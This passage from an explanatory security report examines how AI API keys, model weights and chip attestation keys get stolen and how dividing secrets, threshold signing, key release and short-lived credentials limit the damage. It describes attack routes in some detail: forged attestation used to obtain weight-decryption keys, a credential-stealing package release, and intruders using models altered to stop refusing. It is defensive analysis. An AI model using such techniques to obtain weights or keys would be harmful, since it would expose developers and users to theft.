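Cooper saw the attack as one of a series on platform companies, and other reports from the same month support him. OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, said that a breach of its online console had affected 1.4% of its users and might have exposed their keys (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk*, 2026). On 30 October the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all their variables, and some customers had already reported unauthorised use of their AI keys (Bot Mutiny, *Northflank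 Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach*, 2026).

#### One key for three weeks

METR's own loss involved a single key. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a fault in the researcher's software left the server open to the internet for several days. A thief took an API key from the server and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The AI developer had given METR the credits for free.

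The theft from Railway exposed up to 100,000 workspaces but led to only slightly more misuse than this one key. The two totals are not strictly comparable, but they are probably close largely because Railway raised the alarm within two days of the break-in, while the misuse at METR went unnoticed for longer. At METR, heavy use and odd error messages were normal, and nobody was paying a bill that might have looked wrong. The key also had no spending limit, because the developer offered no way to set one. A cap of $500 a month would limit a thief to that amount each month, however long the theft went unnoticed.

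The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, so the stolen key gave no access to either. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where it could and began to monitor keys for unusual use. These measures were urgent because METR learned in May that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were probing its systems and may have wanted access to the most advanced models.

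#### A key that nobody revoked

Developers can run LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, on their own computers. This keeps their keys out of a vendor's central store, but they all still depend on the software's publisher. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces an attack in October 2026 to May, when the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key.

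Five months later somebody used that key to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and released a version of the software that stole its users' credentials. The version was available for about two hours. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though the number of victims may be much lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the release, the thief was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

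LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks after an earlier incident in March. These changes were not enough in October, because the attacker had a valid key. Deleting the published file did not affect copies that others had already made. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project does not disable the secrets in it.

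### Unlocking a model only on a checked machine

None of these thefts gave anyone a copy of a commercial model, because the weights stayed on the AI companies' servers and the thieves could only send requests. But developers also run models on rented servers or in a customer's data centre, where somebody else controls the machine. Encryption protects the weights on the disk, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, and the server's owner might then copy them.

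One answer is to give the weight-decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a system, which their company, Confidential.ai, develops.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The key goes under the control of a key service.
2. A rented server starts a protected virtual machine, which creates a new key pair for itself.
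3. The virtual machine sends the key service an attestation report that also covers the new public key and, if the server has a GPU, the GPU's evidence.
4. The service checks the report much as the hospital's verifier checked its rented GPU, and compares the hash of the software with a list of approved software.
5. If everything is in order, the service gives the virtual machine a certificate and releases the weight-decryption key to it. The key stays in protected memory, and the virtual machine uses it to unlock the weights.

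An administrator at the cloud company can start, stop or delete the virtual machine but sees only encrypted data. If he changes the software to send the weights elsewhere, the software's hash changes, and the service does not release the key.

Protecting weights with confidential computing now slows responses only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that a well-configured server answered requests 1–3% more slowly with the protection than without it. A company that needs 100 servers would therefore need at most about four more. Poorly configured systems lost 30–40% of their speed, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13% even with proper configuration. Developers therefore have less reason to protect weights this way during training, when a thief could also copy them. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai,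 though they tested the same server both ways and published the unfavorable results too. They did not test whether the protection resists attack.

#### Where the central secret goes

The key service now holds the key instead of the cloud company, and it may hold the keys to many models. Asad and colleagues run their service in a protected virtual machine that others can check by attestation, which protects the key while the service is handling it. But they also let a company keep its secrets in an existing store outside the protected area. A small program inside the protected area fetches a secret from that store when an approved machine requests it. An intruder who broke into the store could take the keys without passing attestation.

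The list of approved software needs as much protection as the decryption keys, because anyone who can add an entry to it can decide which programs receive the weights. Guarding the keys closely adds little security if dozens of engineers can edit the list.

The key service also cannot inspect the chip directly, so it relies on a chain of certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and therefore on the signing keys and chip secrets that those companies hold. A thief with the maker's signing key, or the attestation key of one genuine processor, could make an unprotected machine pass for a safe one. The service would then release the key to the model's weights, even though it was working as designed. The developer could lose its model through a theft from a chip maker with which it had no contract.

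Chuang and colleagues showed with TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server can extract such a key. Asad and colleagues cite this attack and put it outside the scope of their design. They trust the company that houses the server not to tamper with the hardware, but assume that its software may be hostile. They acknowledge that in a public cloud, one company usually both houses the servers and runs the software. The distinction makes sense if the attacker is a dishonest administrator who never enters the data center, but not if the company itself wants to steal the model.

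A forged attestation also does more lasting harm when it is used to get a key from a key service than when it misreports a chip's location. An inspector can visit the site the following month and correct a false location report, but a thief needs only one successful forgery to obtain the key.

### Replacing a key and losing a model

An owner can replace an API key in minutes by creating a new one, installing it and revoking the old one. Login tokens are even easier to replace. Railway invalidated every user's session and token at once on the evening of 21 October, and its users only had to sign in again. SecurID customers could do the same only by replacing their fobs, which took far longer. The owner can end the thief's access in all these cases if somebody notices the theft and remembers to revoke the key.

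Revoking a stolen key does not undo what the thief has already done with it. If the buyers of Railway's stolen keys collected a model's answers for distillation, they still have those answers. Protecting the weights would not have prevented this either, and Asad and colleagues list distillation among the attacks their system does not address.

A developer has no such remedy for copied weights. The thief can alter the model and run it on his own computers, where the developer can't suspend his account, limit his spending or read logs of his use. According to Wiz, whose findings Cooper and colleagues cite, the intruder at Railway was using AI models that somebody had altered to stop them from refusing harmful requests. Making such an alteration generally requires the weights.

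The size of the weights gives the developer some protection against theft. One of the models that Asad and Grunseid tested has 229 billion weights, which take up about 115 gigabytes at four bits each. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 15 minutes, and a monitoring system may notice that much data leaving. A decryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, which can fit in a single message.

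But the thief does not have to take the encrypted weights and the key at the same time. With key release, the encrypted file may sit in ordinary cloud storage, where copying it might cause little alarm because nobody can read it without the key. If the thief gets the key a year later, he can decrypt his copy, just as a spy who has recorded encrypted phone calls can decrypt them after stealing the SIM key. The developer may have re-encrypted the weights under a new key by then, but that protects only the developer's stored file, not the thief's copy.

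## What dividing the secrets would change for AI systems

A chip maker or an AI company can arrange its secrets so that one break-in exposes only some of them. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft that NIST published for comment, Barker and Barker (2025) advise designing systems so that the loss of one key exposes as little as possible, for example by giving each user or small group a separate key. Such a design limits the damage even from an undetected theft, which they call the worst kind.

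A developer can keep few copies of a model's weights and still divide the power to unlock them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five levels of security for AI companies, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Every copy is the same secret, so each extra server is another place from which to steal the whole model. Division helps only if each place holds a different secret, or a share that is useless alone.

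Five measures were available in late 2026, and they contain different thefts.

| Measure | Theft it contains | Theft it does not contain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores or factory authorities | Copying of one store, which exposes only the devices in it | Forgery with one authority's signing key | More sites to staff and guard |
| Threshold signing | Copying of too few shares to make a signature | Deception of enough holders into signing | Each signature waits for several holders |
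| Hardware security module with limits on use | Copying of the key, and misuse beyond the limits | Misuse within the limits | Work stops if a limit is too low, so staff must be on call to raise it |
| Keys made on the device | Theft of the maker's archive, since there is none | Extraction from a chip, or forgery by an authority | The maker cannot restore or recompute a key |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Theft of the issuer's key, or repeated theft | The issuing service has to run day and night |

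### A fleet of 4 million chips

Suppose a maker has sold 4 million AI chips and keeps a copy of each chip's secret, as Intel does with its processors' provisioning keys. The probabilities in this and the following examples are invented.

If the maker keeps all the copies in one store with a 5% chance of theft, it will probably lose nothing, but there is one chance in twenty that it loses all 4 million. Its average loss is 200,000. Now suppose it divides the copies equally among a hundred stores, each with an independent 5% chance of theft. Each store holds 40,000 secrets, and on average thieves copy five stores, so the average loss is still 200,000. But the chance that they copy at least one is

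1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Dividing the secrets replaces the maker's small chance of a catastrophic loss with a near certainty of a smaller one. The chance of losing more than ten stores, or 400,000 secrets, is about 1%.

Whether dividing the secrets is worthwhile depends on how many the thief needs. A smuggler who wanted to disguise 140,000 chips would have to steal the contents of four stores, since each chip needs its own identity. A thief who wants the key to a model's weights may need the secret of only one genuine chip, if the key service accepts any of them. Division raises his chance of finding a usable secret from 5% to 99.4%. The developer can prevent this by listing the chips it will accept. If it rents 2,000 chips whose secrets are all in one store, only a theft from that store threatens its model, so the chance returns to 5%.

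The assumption that each small store is as safe as the large one is also optimistic, because a company that pays for guards, monitoring and experienced staff at one site may not pay for them at a hundred.

### Signing keys and imaginary chips

If shared secrets are split among separate stores, a thief who robs one store gets only the secrets of the devices listed there, but a stolen signing key can certify any device. If a hundred factory authorities had each certified 40,000 of the chips, a thief with one authority's key could still certify a million chips that do not exist. With the same invented odds, the chance that somebody could forge chips would rise from 5% with a single authority to 99.4% with a hundred. Revocation would be easier for the maker, as with NVIDIA's factory authorities, because it would have to issue new certificates for 40,000 chips instead of 4 million.

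The maker can also limit forgeries by writing into each authority's certificate which serial numbers it may issue. Headquarters might certify authority 38 only for serial numbers 1,480,001 to 1,520,000. A thief with that authority's key could then forge at most 40,000 identities, each with the same number as a real chip. This works only if verifiers enforce the limit, and Microsoft's mail service failed to enforce a similar one.

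Public logs make forgeries visible. Authorities that certify websites already use them through Certificate Transparency, a system that Google's engineers developed after the DigiNotar breach. An authority submits each certificate to a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. The log returns a signed receipt, and Chrome rejects website certificates without receipts. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

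If a certificate is forged for a chip that doesn't exist, no owner will look for it in the log, so the maker or a regulator would have to compare the log with production records. If the factory made 4 million chips and the log lists 4,000,300 certificates, 300 need explaining. The thief can still forge certificates, but verifiers will reject any that he doesn't publish in the log. Makers may dislike revealing publicly how many chips they produce, though they could give the log only to auditors.

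A fixed register of the chips actually made would stop imaginary chips. The maker records a 32-byte hash of each chip's public key, and the verifier accepts only keys in the register. For 4 million chips, the register takes up 128 megabytes, which any server can store. To create an imaginary chip, a thief with the signing key would also have to add an entry to the register. Once production of a model ends, the maker can close the register, give copies to several independent parties and destroy the authority's signing key, so that no one can later steal it to create chips of that model.

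A register of genuine chips' public keys suits NVIDIA's H100, whose device identity key does not change with its firmware. It suits AMD's processors less well, because each has a different key for every combination of firmware versions. AMD could register chip identifiers instead, but a thief with the authority's signing key could then certify his own public key under a real chip's identifier. Investigators worried about a similar trick at DigiNotar. Neither kind of register helps against a thief who has the private keys of genuine chips, because those chips are already registered.

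### Threshold signing

A threshold scheme reduces the chance that a thief gets a signing key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes several parties producing a signature together "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". If an owner instead splits a key but reassembles it for each signature, an intruder on the machine that reassembles it can copy the whole key.

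The toy key from the first section, whose private number is 7, shows how this is possible. Its signature on the number 5 was 14. The 7 can be split into two shares, 4 for one holder and 3 for another. The first holder raises 5 to the power 4 to get 625, divides by 33 and passes on the remainder, 31. The second raises 5 to the power 3 to get 125, divides by 33 and passes on the remainder, 26. Anyone can then multiply 31 by 26 to get 806 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. This is the same signature, and neither holder has revealed a share or seen the 7. In a real scheme, the shares are large random numbers, so knowing one is no help in working out the other.

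That version needs both holders. A three-of-five scheme can use Shamir's method, in which each share is a point on a parabola. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two do not.

The verifier checks the 14 with the public numbers 33 and 3, as before. NIST is asking for schemes with this property, which would let a maker divide a root key without changing any chip or verifier already in use. Dividing an existing key would not stop anyone from using a copy made earlier.

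#### What three-of-five would gain

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing its share to the same thief, who needs three. If the holders fail independently, the chance that he gets at least three is

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%.

With one holder it would be 5%. Now add a 1% chance of a shared failure that exposes all five shares at once, such as a flaw in software that every holder uses. The total becomes

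0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%.

About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. Adding two holders and requiring four of the seven to sign would reduce the total risk only to 1.02%, while halving the chance of a shared failure would reduce it to about 0.6%. A company would therefore do better to give its five holders different software and administrators than to recruit more holders.

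A threshold scheme can also keep signing available when some key holders are absent. Brandão and Peralta point out that a party with sole access to a key is a point of failure for availability as well as secrecy. If a lone holder is unavailable on 5% of days, nobody can sign on about 18 days a year. If each member of a three-of-five group is absent that often, independently, the group would lose less than one day of signing every two years on average. Requiring all five would make theft extremely unlikely, but the group could not sign on about 23% of days.

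#### Who approves each signature

People can hold the shares of a root key that is used only a few times a year, but they cannot approve every chip. A factory that makes 4 million chips a year needs a certificate about every eight seconds, day and night, so the holders have to be automatic services. If all five sign whatever the factory's computer sends them, an intruder on that computer can get certificates without stealing any shares. To prevent this, at least three holders would have to check requests against something the intruder does not control, such as a separate count of the chips leaving the line.

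A maker could instead have people approve batches of 40,000 chips, which a factory authority would then certify. A hundred batches a year means about two approvals a week, which five trained people could manage alongside their other work. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for the list of software that may receive its weight-decryption key. That list changes rarely enough for three of five engineers to examine each new entry, although an urgent fix would have to wait until three were available.

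NIST has not yet issued a standard for threshold signing. By November 2026, it had collected 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds, some for signatures and others for related tools. Three of the proposals, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, would divide keys for ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. NIST had not confirmed a deadline for full submissions, and Brandão and Peralta expect its first report on them around 2027. Companies that safeguard cryptocurrency already use threshold signatures with older algorithms, so a chip maker need not wait for NIST, but it would have to choose a scheme without a standard.

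### Limits on modules, keys made on chips and short-lived credentials

Barker and Barker recommend confining unencrypted keys to protected equipment such as hardware security modules and tracking each access to them. The DigiNotar intruder could use the key without copying it, because the modules signed whatever the server he controlled requested. Some modules can limit how often a key signs. In the example fleet, if each of the hundred authorities certifies its 40,000 chips over a year, it issues about 110 certificates a day. With a daily limit of 150, an intruder who controlled one authority's server for two weeks could get at most 2,100 certificates, and fewer if the factory's own requests were using part of the limit.

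A limit on how many certificates can be issued is useful when the harm grows with the number of forgeries. It would be a serious obstacle to disguising 140,000 smuggled chips. It would not have saved DigiNotar, whose intruder obtained 531 known false certificates in eleven days, fewer than 50 a day, and needed only one to impersonate Google. The limit also creates a new target, because a factory with a rush order needs somebody who can raise it, and an intruder can attack that person's account.

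Having chips make their own keys is the only one of these measures that leaves no archive for a thief to copy. It is also less convenient for the maker. If Intel kept no copies of its processors' keys, each processor would have to send in its new public key after a security update, and owners of offline machines would have to arrange this themselves.

For model access, expiry is often the cheapest protection. The thief who took METR's API key used about $600,000 of credit in three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. Suppose the researcher's keys had expired daily and the exposed server had been open for five days. The thief could have collected new keys until the server closed, and at the same rate would have used about $143,000.

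Chips can use short-lived credentials too, but this makes an outage of the issuing service more harmful. Suppose the 4 million chips renew their credentials at the moment they expire, spread evenly over time, and the service fails for six hours. A million chips lose their credentials if each credential lasts a day, compared with about 11,000 if each lasts 90 days. Renewing each credential halfway through its life would avoid both losses, but with one-day credentials it would leave only twelve hours to repair the service. Barker and Barker suggest keeping keys that authorise access for less than two years, which is long for a model access credential but short compared with the seven-year certificates that AMD issues for its chips.

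### Failures that reach every compartment

The calculation for the hundred stores assumed that they fail independently. If the maker derives all 4 million secrets from one master secret, dividing them among the stores doesn't protect them from a thief who has the master secret and can recompute them all. Even with separately generated secrets, a 1% chance of a failure that exposes every store would raise the chance of losing all 4 million from practically zero to 1%, and the average loss from 200,000 to 238,000. The chance of total loss would still be lower than the 5% with one store.

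Software is probably the most common link between compartments, since few companies write or buy several different systems to do the same job. The chips in Estonia's national identity cards made their own keys, so there was no archive to steal. But about 750,000 cards made them with the same faulty software, and in 2017 researchers showed that an attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's private key from its public key.

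Shared administrators can also defeat the division. If one engineer can log in to all hundred stores, or reset the passwords of all five holders, a thief who takes over that engineer's account can get every secret. Splitting this access among several administrators requires more staff and slows repairs, because no one person can fix everything. A small company may be unable to afford the extra staff, and could reduce its risk more by deleting secrets it does not need.

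A weak algorithm is worse than any of these, because an attacker can exploit it without breaking in. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 times 11 can work out that the toy private key is 7, whether its owner keeps it in a vault or in five shares on five continents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with the company's own AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use was affected. The proposals NIST received that autumn included Kettle, a scheme for dividing HAWK keys. Such a scheme cannot make the underlying algorithm stronger, however well it divides a key.

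### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency urged the operators of US national security systems to replace older public-key cryptography faster, after AI companies told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported faster replacement in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Intel, AMD and NVIDIA did not sign it, but that is little evidence of their own plans.

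Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They now plan to replace their own systems by the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended, and to finish the most critical ones before then.

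The companies did not name an algorithm or publish their methods, so it is unknown how the findings affect chip attestation. The findings seem to concern public-key algorithms, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace those algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said he had been briefed: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." (Elliptic-curve methods do the same job as RSA with shorter keys.) This advice about what to replace does not establish that anyone has broken either method.

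The findings cover the attestation systems in wide use. Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's H100 all use elliptic-curve keys for attestation, and AMD's authorities certify its processors' keys with RSA signatures. If the findings allowed an attacker to compute such private keys from public ones, the attacker could start with the maker's root key, since every verifier stores its public half. Threshold signing, hardware security modules and separate factories would not prevent this.

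#### Post-quantum signatures on chips

Version 2 of Caliptra, an open chip-security design, adds ML-DSA keys to the elliptic-curve keys of earlier versions, so a chip built to it can have an identity of each kind. But Caliptra is a design for chipmakers to include in their own products, and it is unclear which AI chips on sale in December 2026 contain version 2.

New firmware might let older chips create an ML-DSA key and sign reports with it. But somebody has to confirm that the new key belongs to the chip, and on an H100 the natural way is a certificate signed with the elliptic-curve key in its fuses. An attacker who could compute the elliptic-curve key could use it to certify a false ML-DSA key. Owners and makers would therefore have to record the genuine new keys before anyone could do this, which is a good reason to begin while officials still see no immediate threat.

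Deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography also shorten the time available. Brandão and Peralta give 2035 as the year NIST plans to stop approving signatures that a quantum computer could break. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order has moved the deadline for federal agencies to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA also told operators to identify equipment that they cannot update. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, the agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A GPU with a fixed elliptic-curve identity could be one example.

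ML-DSA may itself need to be replaced. Otto reports that separate Anthropic research, published earlier the same week, weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA and its companion standard for encryption. Anthropic found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said this research was unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

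A maker can divide its trust between algorithms as well as between people. Brandão and Peralta describe hybrid schemes, which combine an older algorithm with a post-quantum one and stay secure as long as either does. A maker could also pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, a NIST signature standard based on hash functions. The two rest on different mathematics, so a discovery that broke one would not be enough to forge a certificate. Each signature would take several thousand bytes instead of about a hundred, which hardly matters in a data centre. The verifier must require both signatures, since an attacker could otherwise leave out the one they could not forge.

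### Giving deployed chips new identities

Whether a chip can recover depends on what the thief took. If the thief stole only an authority's signing key, a new authority can recertify the chips' existing keys. At 50 certificates a second, issuing 4 million takes about 22 hours. Verifiers can download the new certificates, as AMD's customers already do with theirs, so the certificates don't have to be stored in the chips.

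The harder task is deciding which chips should get a new certificate. A thief who invents a chip can prove possession of its private key as easily as the owner of a real one can, so the maker needs a production record that the thief could not alter. DigiNotar kept its logs on its certificate servers, where the intruder could alter them. A record stored elsewhere would let the maker quickly identify the real chips.

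If the thief took the secrets inside the chips, the maker needs a way to change the identity itself. Estonia could do this for its affected cards. The government suspended their certificates, and holders could update the cards online or at an office and create new keys with a different algorithm. Among AI servers, Intel's multiprocessor machines can replace their platform keys but not their fused secrets, and the owner of a Caliptra chip can add a second identity. AMD's cloud customers load their shared kind of key themselves, so they should be able to load keys derived from a new seed. The published descriptions of the H100 give no way to replace the device identity key in its fuses. If a thief had copies of those keys, owners would have to rely on inspections, or on a separate security device in the server, until they replaced the GPUs.

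Replacing a root key is slow for a different reason, which Barker and Barker note is that everyone who relies on the key must install a new one, usually by expensive physical procedures. They add that this may justify elaborate precautions against losing it. For chip attestation, every verifier would need updating, including those run by hospitals, cloud companies and regulators the maker may not know about. Until a verifier is updated, it will accept the thief's chips if it still trusts the old root, or reject genuine ones if it has removed that root.

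#### Honest users during a revocation

When a maker revokes an authority, the chips under it keep computing but fail their checks. A hospital cannot confirm that its rented GPU is safe for patient records. A key service will not release a model's weights to a server that restarts, although servers already running may continue. An auditor who sees 1,000 declared GPUs fail on the same morning cannot tell from the failures alone whether any are missing. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could steal and publish one authority's key, leaving the maker little choice but to revoke that authority. Dividing 4 million chips evenly among a hundred authorities would limit the disruption to 40,000 chips.

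A public log can spare many of these users. Barker and Barker explain that a signed message may still be trustworthy after a key theft if the recipient had it before the theft. The same reasoning applies to certificates. If a thief copied an authority's key on 15 June, verifiers could still accept certificates that a log had recorded by 14 June, because the thief could not have made them. The authority's own dates would not be enough, since the thief could backdate forgeries. The maker also has to know when the theft happened, and Microsoft never found out when its signing key was stolen.

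A maker could avoid almost all of the interruption by having two authorities, with separate keys, software and administrators, each certify every chip at the factory. Verifiers would normally use the first certificate, and the maker would keep the second authority's key offline between production batches. If a thief stole the first authority's key, verifiers would switch to the second set of certificates without waiting for new ones. M'Raihi and colleagues' reserve master keys for login tokens worked in much the same way. This approach requires a second signature for each chip and a second team to make it. A second certificate would not help if somebody stole the chips' own private keys, because both certificates certify the same key.
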